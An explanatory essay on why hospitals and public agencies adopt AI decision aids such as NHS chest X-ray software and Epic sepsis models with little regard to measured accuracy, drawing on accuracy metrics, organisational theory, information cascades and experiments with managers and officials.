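# Why institutions adopt AI decision aids largely independently of their measured accuracy

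## What adoption and accuracy mean, and how the claim can be tested

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person or office a prediction, score, flag or recommendation to use in a decision. Hospitals use these tools to read scans and warn of infections, public agencies use them to pick out suspect claims, and firms use them to screen applicants or give employees a language model to consult when making decisions. Many researchers in information systems, medicine and public administration doubt that organisations simply choose the tools that are most often right. Other possible explanations include payment, an existing supplier, a government mandate, fear of blame and the wish to keep up with similar organisations (one form of what sociologists call isomorphic pressure). How much accuracy adds to these explanations is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on what one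 means by adoption and accuracy.

In 2023 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, set up a £21 million fund to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of the 124 acute hospital trusts, which run NHS hospitals. A large part of the aim was to find lung cancer sooner. In the same year the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, assessed 14 products for reading the chest X-rays that family doctors request. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, ten of the 14 had no relevant evidence, no study had compared one product with another, and there was no benchmark for a product to meet. The committee concluded that hospitals should use the software only in research.

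The purchase went ahead. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the regional networks that made it and counted sixteen bidders and two winners. Some selection panel members said they lacked the confidence to tell the bids apart.

This purchase does not clearly show a disregard for accuracy. NICE's advice covered only family doctors' referrals, and several networks wanted the software for other patients too. The government also meant the fund to help produce the missing evidence, as NICE itself noted. And the panels did care about what they called quality. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that quality carried between 40% and 80% of the marks and price between 20% and 50%. The winners ranked first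 to third on quality and anywhere from first to seventh on price, so some panels passed over cheaper bids for one they judged better. It is less clear whether a quality score has much to do with how often the software is right about a patient, since nobody had compared the products.

### From selection to withdrawal

Adoption is an organisation's decision to buy a tool or switch it on. In England, that decision was spread over two years. The networks first selected a supplier, some from paperwork alone and some after a presentation. NHS England had expected signed contracts by November 2023, but the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. The trusts then had to connect the software to their image archives and get approval from their safety committees. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts had it working in clinical services,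 and by June 2025, 43 had.

Daily use is a separate matter. Radiologists were supposed to look at the software's reading only after finishing their own, but a contract does not determine whether they look at it or change their minds when they do. The institution later decides whether to keep paying for the tool (retention) or to switch it off or let its contract lapse (withdrawal).

Accuracy can matter at one of these points and not at another. Before going live, some English trusts ran the software in "shadow mode", on real scans but with no influence on care. They did this mainly to check that data flowed properly, but it is also the natural time for a local evaluation, a test on the organisation's own data. Because this stage came after the contract was awarded, a bad result could have led a trust to delay the launch or change a setting, but could not have affected which of the sixteen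 bidders won.

A similar case in Maryland concerns the decision to keep a tool. Baltimore County's public schools signed a $2.66 million contract, running to May 2027, for software that looks for guns in security-camera footage, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). The software later mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and police drew their weapons on the student. School officials called for retraining, The Baltimore Banner reported. One false alarm is little evidence of an error rate, but the officials' response concerned how staff use the tool, not whether to have it. Two researchers may both write about "adoption" and reach opposite conclusions about accuracy without really disagreeing, because one counts contracts and the other counts the alerts that staff act on.

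### What the accuracy figures measure

Measured accuracy is how often a tool's outputs are right on a stated test, by a stated metric. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. A nurse who hears an alarm wants to know something else, namely the chance that this alarm is correct. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is:

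positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 50 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have a condition, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 patients without the condition, so about 30% of its alarms are correct. At a second hospital, where only 10 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the same tool flags 8 of them and 99 of the other 990, so about 7.5% of its alarms are correct. Staff at the second hospital will probably learn to ignore the tool.

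Real figures are similar. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the paper's chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Its positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

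Makers and researchers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a tool scores a random true case above a random non-case. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing tools but a poor guide to how well a tool will work on a ward. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic Systems in four US health systems. The threshold at each site was set so that the model caught 60% of cases.

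| Health system | Stays with sepsis (after exclusions) | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but four in five of its alarms were false because sepsis was rare there. If its sepsis rate had matched Oregon's, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half its alarms would have been correct.

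That last calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they vary too. NICE's committee pointed out that inpatients and emergency patients are more likely than family doctors' patients to have advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray, so a tool tested on the first group may do worse on the second. Measured accuracy also depends on how a "case" is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for the same model under three definitions of sepsis.

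Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every risk it gives were halved, its AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who treats patients above a 10% risk would miss some of them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats calibration as crucial and notes that studies report it less often than discrimination, the ranking ability that AUROC measures.

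### Whose figure, and of what

Buyers usually see the maker's own accuracy figure first. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for the second version of its sepsis model. External validation is a test by people other than the maker, on data the tool was not built on. Wong and colleagues found a range of 0.82 to 0.92 in their external validation, which supports Epic's figures, so makers' figures are not always inflated. Several outside teams had found that the first version was poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it.

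Even a good external validation cannot replace a local evaluation. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of many models, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.913, but an expected range of 0.660 to 0.983 in a comparable new setting. A hospital can therefore infer rather little from the average alone about how a model will perform there.

All these figures describe the software alone, but hospitals mostly buy software for a person to use. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a retrospective study of 2,568 chest X-rays in which radiologists scored 0.71 unaided and 0.81 with the software's help, while the software alone scored 0.96. A hospital that bought the software because of the 0.96 score would get performance closer to 0.81 unless it let the software decide by itself, and none of the products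 that NICE assessed was approved for that.

LungIMPACT, a randomised trial led by Nick Woznitza, tested the effect on patient outcomes in five NHS trusts, using 93,326 X-rays. The software read every image, and on randomly chosen days it also moved suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue, a function that eight of the ten English networks had wanted. Prioritisation cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. Woznitza told Clinical Services Journal that the main delays came after the report, such as in waiting for a CT appointment or a clinic slot. The team doubts that a somewhat more accurate product would have changed the result.

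### Three versions of the claim

The claim that institutions adopt decision aids independently of their measured accuracy can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The claim can mean that accuracy was unknown when the organisation chose. To test this, one has to reconstruct what information the buyers had at the time. The English purchase fits this reading fairly well, at least for family doctors' patients. But panel members complained of too much technical documentation, so the bids may well have contained accuracy figures that the panels could not use. "Unknown" then has to mean unknown for the patients in question, or unknown to the people choosing. Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally first.

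A stronger version of the claim holds that buyers knew the accuracy and it did not change their choice. Showing this requires evidence that they had the figures, understood them, and would have chosen the same tool had the figures been different. Purchase records almost never establish the last part, so experiments that vary the figures are useful. In June 2026, less than three months after LungIMPACT appeared, the government pledged £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029, as Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reported. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the software "proven technology". The pledge is weak evidence for the stronger version, partly because the trial concerned outcomes more than accuracy. LungIMPACT tested using the software to move X-rays up the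 queue, and both arms had the software, so the result leaves open whether having it at all does any good. Ministers may have ignored the trial or read it narrowly, and the announcement is consistent with either.

The sepsis model comes closer. More than 100 organisations were still running Epic's first version in August 2025, three years after the second version came out and after several published tests had found the first inadequate. But this is evidence about retention rather than adoption, and nobody has shown that the people in charge had read those tests.

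In the mildest version of the claim, a tool must be accurate enough to sell, but other factors decide whether institutions adopt it after that. English suppliers had to win a place on a national framework before they could bid, which meant complying with the medical-device regulator's rules, data-protection law and a cybersecurity scheme. Such thresholds vary in how much accuracy they require. Experts told NICE that junior doctors must reach a set standard before they may report chest X-rays and that software needed an equivalent.

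### Restriction of range

A minimum accuracy standard makes the stronger version of the claim hard to test. Suppose developers build forty tools with AUROCs spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.95, and a regulator rejects the twenty-five that score below 0.80. Hospitals choose among the other fifteen by price and by how well the software fits their systems, so a researcher who plots those tools' sales against AUROC correctly finds no relation. But the researcher would be wrong to infer that accuracy played no part in adoption, because the regulator had already excluded most of the tools for low accuracy.

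Psychologists have long known this problem, called restriction of range, from tests used to select students and employees. A college has grades only for the applicants it admits, and the link between test scores and grades is weaker among them than in the whole pool, as *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed.

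Statistical corrections can estimate the correlation across the full pool of tools. By the rule of thumb in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, one doubles the observed correlation if the spread among the selected is half the spread in the full pool. A correlation of 0.2 between accuracy and sales among certified tools would then become 0.4 across everything developers had built. But this requires knowing the full spread, and tools that fail certification or are never submitted seldom have a published AUROC. Even in admissions research, where the data are far better, specialists disagree about the size of the adjustment. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* gives one camp's range as 0% to 30% and the other's as 30% to over 70%. The raw correlation is still the right number for studying how hospitals choose among the tools offered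 to them. It misleads only as a measure of accuracy's total effect, which includes any effect before hospitals saw bids.

### When ignoring accuracy is reasonable

A buyer can have good reasons to leave accuracy out of the decision. Lung cancer followed 0.6% of the X-rays in LungIMPACT, so a hospital that takes 10,000 such X-rays a year would see about 60 cancers. If one tool catches 80% of them and its rival 85%, they would find 48 and 51 cancers in a full year, and a difference of three could easily be luck. Woznitza and colleagues planned for 100,000 X-rays to have 600 cancers to study, and five trusts took almost eighteen months to collect nearly that many images. The buyer knows each tool's price, however, as soon as the bids arrive. A hospital that treats two certified products as equals and takes the one that fits its image archive is behaving sensibly, even though its choice will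 look indifferent to accuracy in the data.

This defence gets weaker as the gap between tools grows. Wong and colleagues ran Epic's two sepsis models side by side at the same sensitivity. Depending on the site, 7% to 14% of the old model's alarms were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new model's. A hospital could detect this difference in its own records and act on it without changing supplier.

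## What theories of organisations predict

A hospital that buys a sepsis tool gets more than alarms. It may also get a payment from an insurer, approval from an inspector, or an answer for the lawyer who asks why it had no such tool. To see how these compete with accuracy, suppose that a buyer chooses the tool with the highest total of

B(a) + P + L − C − S

Here a is the tool's accuracy and B(a) is the benefit that depends on it. P is any payment that comes with using the tool, such as the supplement Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for computer-aided mammography. L is legitimacy, including protection from blame. C is the price, and S is the cost of integration, including connecting the tool to existing systems and training staff.

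Suppose a hospital's records system already includes a tool with a benefit of 40. A more accurate rival would have a benefit of 60 but cost 50 to integrate. If the two are otherwise equal, the rival's net benefit is 10 and the existing tool's is 40, so the hospital keeps the existing tool. It would switch only if the rival's benefit rose above 90 or its integration cost fell below 20. The hospital gave accuracy full weight, though its choice might look like indifference to accuracy. When the other terms favour the less accurate tool, the hospital chooses the more accurate one only if its advantage in B exceeds its combined disadvantage in the other terms.

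The difference in B may be small even when the difference in accuracy is large. A better image reader does little for patients whose main delays come after the X-ray report, as in LungIMPACT. The buyer may also not know which tool is better. If two tools differ by 20 in value and a buyer is only 60% sure which is better, the expected advantage of the one it favours is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, and a price difference of 5 outweighs it. Some panel members in England said they could not tell the bids apart, and for them the expected advantage is zero.

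The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats the organisation as one person, when in practice the finance office may receive P, the IT department bears much of S, and the manager who signs the contract gets much of L. It also separates legitimacy from accuracy, although a regulator who insists on good test results makes legitimacy depend on accuracy. Still, the model makes it easier to compare theories, since they differ mainly in which terms they treat as large.

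### What staff believe and what the organisation can manage

Much research on information systems starts from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1986. In this model, people's willingness to use a system depends on how useful and easy to use they believe it is. Davis adapted it from a theory in social psychology that traces behaviour to a person's attitude and to what others expect. Later versions added how much control people feel they have over the behaviour.

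A tool's perceived usefulness can differ from its measured accuracy. A nurse may value a sepsis alarm that is wrong six times out of seven because it reminds her to check a patient again, and a radiologist may see no use in a very accurate image reader that only confirms what she has already seen. The model therefore predicts that uptake will change if staff change their beliefs about a tool, even if its accuracy stays the same, and that an improvement nobody notices will have no effect on uptake.

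Tingling and Parent (2002) point out in *Mimetic Isomorphism and Technology Evaluation* that the model mainly concerns end users, not the people who select and buy technology. It is still somewhat relevant to purchases, because managers have a reason not to buy a tool they expect staff to ignore. But a survey of whether nurses intend to use a tool is weak evidence about why their hospital bought it.

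The technology–organisation–environment framework, which Louis Tornatzky and Mitchell Fleischer set out in 1990, sorts the influences on an organisation's decision to adopt a technology into features of the technology, features of the organisation (its size, spare resources and skills) and features of its surroundings, such as competitors and regulation. Its most distinctive prediction is that much of the variation in adoption comes from differences between buyers. Two hospitals that receive the same offer for the same tool may decide differently because only one of them has a data team. The framework is hard to refute on whether accuracy matters, because it mainly lists possible influences and does little to explain how organisations decide. Accuracy is a feature of the technology, and the framework is compatible with accuracy having a large effect or none.

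### Legitimacy

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt practices their society regards as proper and rational, and that doing so helps them survive "independent of the immediate efficacy of the acquired practices and procedures". Investors, courts and governments are readier to support an organisation that looks properly run. In one of their examples, a company's econometric analyses reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if a plan fails, managers can use the analyses to show that they reached it by prudent means. A risk score could serve the same purposes for a public agency.

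Meyer and Rowan also expected such organisations to keep their official procedures somewhat separate from daily work and to avoid close inspection, because inspection would expose the gap. For decision aids, this predicts that an organisation will announce a tool, staff will seldom act on it, and nobody will check how often it is right. A buyer who wanted the benefit B(a) would have more reason to check. The absence of a local evaluation is therefore evidence for their account, but it is weak evidence, because evaluations are expensive and a single hospital often has too few cases to learn much from one.

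Their argument applies less where customers can easily judge what an organisation produces, because there, they wrote, efficiency often determines success. A bank that bears the losses from card fraud soon finds out what its fraud software missed. A child-protection office that uses a risk score to decide which families to visit rarely learns what would have happened if it had decided differently. If Meyer and Rowan are right, accuracy should matter more to the bank than to the child-protection office.

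The value model makes the same prediction, but on the simpler grounds that the child-protection office cannot estimate *a*. Giving the office an accuracy figure that it trusts and understands could separate the two explanations. The figure should change the office's choice if ignorance was the obstacle, but make little difference if the office wanted the tool mainly to look responsible.

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), took up the question of why organisations in the same field become so alike. They described three pressures, and each leaves a somewhat different trace:

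| Pressure | Where it comes from | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Governments and other bodies on which the organisation depends | Adoption jumps when a mandate takes effect, most of all among those who depend on the body behind it |
| Mimetic | Uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that seem successful | A hospital becomes likelier to buy after hospitals it admires have bought, especially when tools are hard to judge |
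| Normative | Professions, whose members share training and networks | Adoption follows people, for instance when a new chief information officer arrives from a hospital that has the tool |

None of these pressures requires the tool to be accurate, but they are compatible with accuracy. A ministry can mandate only tools that pass a test, and a professional college can teach its members to ask for external validation. Institutional pressure would then make adoption depend on accuracy. The theory explains why organisations converge, but the practices they converge on depend on what the authorities, peers and professions around them reward.

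Organisations that use AI may also become more alike without having copied each other's decision to buy it. Endacott and Leonardi argue in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* that many AI tools learn from the pooled data of all their users and then give each user what suits the average one. One of their examples is email software that suggests "this finds you well" to anyone who types "I hope". So if two agencies' practices converge after they install the same software, this is not evidence that either copied the other's decision to buy it.

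### Information, fashion and blame

Buyers of decision aids usually ask for accuracy figures, but this may not be evidence against the sociologists. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Feldman and March observed that organisations gather more information than they use and still ask for more. This would be wasteful if people wanted information only to improve their choices. Feldman and March explained it by social norms under which asking for information shows that a decision-maker is competent and careful.

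According to *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a post on the blog Eight to Late, decision-makers know that others will judge their choices with hindsight, so they collect material on every outcome they might have to answer for. They also know that people who supply information often want a particular decision, and they learn to discount what they hear. This second reason is quite different from the first, because a hospital that sets aside a maker's AUROC on the grounds that the maker chose the test may care very much about accuracy.

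The signalling account predicts that buyers will request more documents when they expect more scrutiny, and that different figures in those documents would not have changed their choice. Requests made after the decision are especially strong evidence for this account. English panel members complained that they had too much technical documentation, which fits the signalling account but fits simple overload equally well. The account also applies to the tool itself, because a risk score is information too. An agency may buy a risk score for the same reason it commissions a report, and then not read it.

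Management fashion is a related idea, but it makes a different prediction about how adoption changes over time. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) complained that innovation researchers tended to assume that any innovation that spreads must benefit its adopters. This assumption made it hard to ask how inefficient innovations spread or why organisations reject efficient ones. He added three accounts to the usual one, in which organisations choose what works: a powerful outside body imposes the innovation, organisations follow consultants and other fashion-setters, or organisations imitate one another. He thought these processes could operate alongside efficient choice, so evidence of fashion in a market does not rule out a role for accuracy.

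In later work, Abrahamson (1996) held that a fashionable technique must appear both rational and progressive, meaning newer and better than what came before. A new tool with no record of external validation may therefore seem more progressive than an old one with a sound record. Aksom notes in the *International Journal of Organizational Analysis* that fashion theory and institutional theory agree that organisations adopt innovations mainly for social gain. Institutional theory implies that a practice should last once everyone takes it for granted, whereas fashion theory implies that its popularity should pass. If hospitals dropped a whole class of tools within a few years, with no new evidence about accuracy and no change in payment, that would favour fashion theory.

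Blame avoidance concerns the person who decides more than the organisation. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in the 1980s that politicians often work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Meyer and Rowan made a similar point about techniques, whose use "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". A hospital manager might have to choose between a well-known tool that misses 20 cases a year and an obscure one that misses 17. If a patient dies, a manager who chose the well-known tool can point to all the other hospitals that use it. Choosing the obscure tool may have saved three patients, but nobody can identify them, and the manager has to explain an unusual choice.

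This account predicts that the same manager, facing the same two tools, will choose differently depending on who will review the decision. The direction is less certain because it depends on what the reviewers would ask. If they would ask what other hospitals use, the manager has a reason to choose the same tool as those hospitals, but if they would ask for test results, fear of blame makes the manager give accuracy more weight. Fear of blame alone therefore does not tell us whether accuracy matters, and researchers also have to report what the decision-maker expected to have to defend.

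Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* suggests why AI might particularly suit a cautious institution. Software applies the same rule every time, which helps an organisation under pressure to show that its procedures are fair, and a score of 73 out of 100 looks more rigorous than an interviewer's impression. When something goes wrong, responsibility is spread among the people who chose the data, built the model and acted on its output. Jemielniak draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator takes the blame for a failure that the automated system did much to cause. If so, a tool that protects a hospital may leave its nurses open to blame, and managers would probably be keener on it than staff. The essay is conceptual, however, and has no data on adoption.

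### How careful buyers can spread a bad tool

The theories so far all assume that buyers have some motive besides accuracy or a mistaken belief about it, but an information cascade can occur without either. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues, defines a cascade as a situation in which it is optimal for people to act without regard to their private information. In the following example, every buyer wants only a good tool and reasons correctly.

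Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad. Hospitals decide one after another whether to buy it. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see earlier hospitals' decisions but not their trial results. A hospital buys the tool if it is more likely to be good than bad, and tosses a coin if the odds are even.

The first hospital simply follows its trial. If it buys, the second hospital can infer that the first trial was favourable. When its own trial is favourable too, it buys. When its own trial is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and it tosses the coin. Two purchases in a row can therefore come about in two ways:

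| Route to two purchases | Probability if the tool is good | Probability if the tool is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both trials favourable | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First trial favourable, second unfavourable, coin lands on "buy" | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
| Total | 0.595 | 0.195 |

Now consider a third hospital that has seen both purchases and whose own trial went badly. An unfavourable trial has a probability of 0.3 if the tool is good and 0.7 if it is bad, so the probability that the tool is good is

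(0.595 × 0.3) ÷ (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.1785 ÷ 0.315 ≈ 0.57

The third hospital buys even though its own trial was unfavourable, and it is right to do so given what it knows. It would also have bought after a favourable trial, so the fourth hospital learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position. The same is true of every later hospital, so a hundred purchases contain no more information than the first two.

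The first two hospitals both buy a bad tool 19.5% of the time. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the third hospital, giving a bad tool another chance. In the long run, about 25% of bad tools take over the market (0.195 ÷ 0.79). If the first 25 hospitals had published their tr
 results instead, the majority result would have been wrong less than 2% of the time. These figures assume that a hospital in doubt flips a coin. If it always followed its own trial, the first two hospitals would both buy a bad tool only 9% of the time.

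A cascade also removes the reason to run a trial, because a hospital will not pay for a trial whose result cannot change its decision. Buyers who install a tool without evaluating it locally may therefore still care only about accuracy.

A cascade breaks more easily than copying for legitimacy. Suppose that after the first two purchases somebody publishes an unfavourable test that is no more reliable than one hospital's own trial. A third hospital whose trial also went badly now puts the probability that the tool is good at about 0.36, and declines, so private trials affect decisions again. A hospital that had copied its peers to look respectable would not have this reason to respond to the test. The organisations that kept Epic's first sepsis model despite poor published results therefore do not look like a pure cascade, although they may have kept it because of the cost of changing versions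 or because they had not read the tests.

In real markets, unlike in the example, hospitals have different patients, so one hospital's purchase is weaker evidence of what another should do. Larger buyers may also run much better trials. According to the survey, people can also settle on the same choice without being in a cascade, so a run of identical purchases does not prove that one has occurred.

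### Have researchers shown that organisations imitate?

Much of the institutional case rests on imitation, but critics doubt that researchers have often demonstrated it. In 1999, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed how American researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's theory. They found that researchers tended to interpret similar behaviour as imitation when coercion or professional norms might explain it equally well, and they attributed this to American academics' reluctance to discuss power. These explanations are hard to separate in the English chest X-ray programme, which combined central funding, joint purchasing by neighbouring trusts and a shared profession.

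Which pressure leads hospitals to adopt a tool may not matter much for whether accuracy drives adoption, since all the pressures enter the value model outside B(a). But it matters a great deal for predicting what happens when one of them stops. Hospitals that bought because of a mandate might drop the tool when the mandate ends, but hospitals that copied one another would have no reason to.

A more damaging objection is that organisations may act alike because the same thing happened to all of them. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, illustrate this with the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Michael Jensen had earlier found that companies were more likely to leave Andersen when others had left, and he interpreted this as imitation driven by anxiety about status. But Andersen was collapsing,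 so its clients had to leave whatever the others did.

Barnett and colleagues instead studied where the clients went, using 527 companies that moved to one of the four remaining big auditors between October 2001 and August 2002. They defined each company's nearest rivals as the three next larger and three next smaller firms in its industry. Companies did not favour the auditors that these rivals used. The odds of choosing a rival's auditor were 2% lower than for other auditors, a difference well within chance. Companies seemed to avoid the auditors of their smaller rivals, perhaps for fear that an auditor would leak their secrets. The odds of choosing one were 17.5% lower, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. In a further sample of 3,073 companies, those whose auditor took on one of their rivals had 62% higher odds of leaving that auditor the next year.

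This is a better test than most of its predecessors, because the companies did not choose when to change auditor, but it is still only moderate evidence against imitation. The data are compatible with odds anywhere from about 22% lower to 21% higher, so the test could have missed a modest pull towards rivals' auditors. The analysis also controls for an auditor's share of the client's industry, which it treats as a measure of expertise. Companies did favour auditors with a larger share. This may have been because such auditors knew the industry better, but the result would be the same if companies followed their industry as a whole and paid no special attention to their six nearest rivals.

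The result may carry over only partly to decision aids. A company has a reason to avoid its rival's auditor, because the auditor sees its plans and customer list. A hospital that uses the same image-reading software as a nearby hospital gives away much less, and may gain someone to call when the software fails. The big four auditors were also familiar firms, whereas DiMaggio and Powell expected imitation mainly under uncertainty. Barnett and colleagues fairly answer complaints about the setting by pointing out that supporters of the imitation theory had already chosen it as a good example.

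In an experiment with 348 managers, Tingling and Parent avoided the problem of common causes by choosing at random who was told that a competitor had bought a product. Evidence from real purchases is still subject to this problem, but some studies distinguish between kinds of imitation rather than just counting similar choices. Haunschild and Miner's *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (1997) examined which investment bank companies hired as adviser on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. It distinguished copying what many others do, copying what certain kinds of company do (large ones, for instance) and copying what appears to have worked. All three occurred independently of one another. A common cause could still explain the results, but it would have to produce three separate patterns.

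Their findings also suggest that imitation would help accurate tools to spread only if the tools' results were highly visible. Uncertainty made companies more likely to copy common choices, but no more likely to copy successful ones. They copied success only when the outcome was highly visible, as acquisition prices are when newspapers report them. Newspapers don't report how many false alarms a tool causes on another hospital's wards.

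## Experiments in which managers and officials choose between tools

In the summer of 2001, Tingling and Parent ran their experiment on imitation, in which they randomly chose which managers heard about a competitor's purchase. The 348 participants were Canadian decision-makers, and about half were directors or vice-presidents in charge of information systems.

Participants imagined that their organisation had compared two new products and given one 161 points out of 225 and the other 156. The products did much the same job but were incompatible. The invitation mentioned VHS and Betamax, rival video formats of which only one survived. One group saw only the scores, and the others also read a sentence of trade-show news about a competitor.

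| News about a competitor | Participants | Chose the higher-scored product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 90.8% |
| A competitor had selected the lower-scored product | 93 | 73.1% |
| A high-performing competitor had selected it | 97 | 62.9% |
| A competitor had rejected the higher-scored product | 71 | 74.6% |

When managers heard that an ordinary competitor had chosen the lower-scored product, their support for the higher-scored one fell by 18 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be from 7 to 29 points. The effect was 28 points when the competitor was a high performer, but the extra ten points could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that some managers follow competitors, but much weaker evidence that they prefer to follow successful ones.

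Nine in ten managers followed the evaluation's recommendation when they had no news of a competitor, and more than six in ten still did when a high-performing competitor had chosen the other product. The scores differed only slightly, yet they clearly affected most managers' choices, so Tingling and Parent's conclusion that product evaluations may be "more ornamental than substantive" seems too strong.

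### Was it a mistake to follow the competitor?

A lead of five points is about 2% of the scale, and Tingling and Parent deliberately kept it within the margin of error of such evaluations. A manager who cared only about quality could reasonably have given it little weight. Suppose the higher-scored product has a 55% chance of really being better, and the competitor picks the better of two products 60% of the time. Once the competitor has picked the other product, the chance that the higher-scored one is better falls to

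(0.55 × 0.4) ÷ (0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.6) ≈ 0.45

The manager should now switch, for the same reason that hospitals in an information cascade make purchases that contradict their own trial results. The hint about VHS and Betamax gave managers another reason to switch. If only one product will survive, a competitor's purchase of a product makes it slightly more likely to be the survivor, whatever its quality. This second reason applies less to most decision aids, because two hospitals can use different sepsis models without either model becoming useless.

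The experiment never varied the gap, so we can't infer from it how large a lead would outweigh a competitor's example. Epic's newer sepsis model had nearly twice the older one's share of correct alarms. If managers ignored a difference that large because of a remark at a trade show, that would be much stronger evidence that accuracy matters little. Tingling and Parent thought there was probably a minimum quality below which nobody would adopt a product, and they called for experiments that vary the evaluation as well as the endorsement.

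Only about 10% of the 3,426 people invited gave usable answers. The comparison between groups is still fair because they all came from the same pool of volunteers, but the size of the effect is harder to generalise. Managers who tend to copy others may have been more willing to take part, as Tingling and Parent acknowledge, but so may managers with a particular interest in evaluating technology.

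The invented setting matters more, because participants did not have to live with their choice and could not ask the competitor why it had chosen as it did. They also saw only a total score, because the researchers expected managers who saw the breakdown to reweight the criteria to suit themselves, as real buyers can. Still, one participant said that having too little information to decide was typical of the job, and another said it was not unusual to go against such an evaluation. The total score covered many criteria, so the experiment is about measured quality in general, and accuracy would be at most one part of it.

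### Italian officials and the ministry's advice

Competitors are only one possible source of pressure, and probably not the main one for a public office. In *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices*, Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues (2018) tested coercive, mimetic and normative pressure separately in eight experiments with 764 Italian public employees. In the first two, participants imagined running a school district and choosing between two equally priced management software packages, Sigma and Orion. A control group read only about the packages. The other groups also read that the ministry's guidelines suggested Orion, that the districts with the best reputations would adopt it, or that their own professional association recommended it.

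Experiment 1 described the packages as equally good. Experiment 2, with different participants, described Orion's performance as "slightly worse".

| Who favoured Orion | Chose Orion when the packages were equal | Chose Orion when it was slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 43.6% | 11.9% |
| The ministry | 85.7% | 41.3% |
| The best-regarded districts | 85.0% | 33.3% |
| The professional association | 80.9% | 24.0% |

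Each kind of pressure made people more likely to choose the worse package, and the ministry's advice more than tripled the share who did. But the information about performance also had a large effect. Among people who knew that the ministry favoured Orion, the share who chose it fell from 85.7% to 41.3% when they were told it was "slightly worse".

In one experiment, about 44% of participants chose Orion when it was equally good and nobody recommended it. In the other, about 41% chose it when it was slightly worse and the ministry recommended it. The ministry's advice therefore roughly offset a slight disadvantage in performance, while the professional association's advice offset only part of it. This comparison is approximate because the experiments used separate samples and nobody knows how large a difference participants took "slightly worse" to mean.

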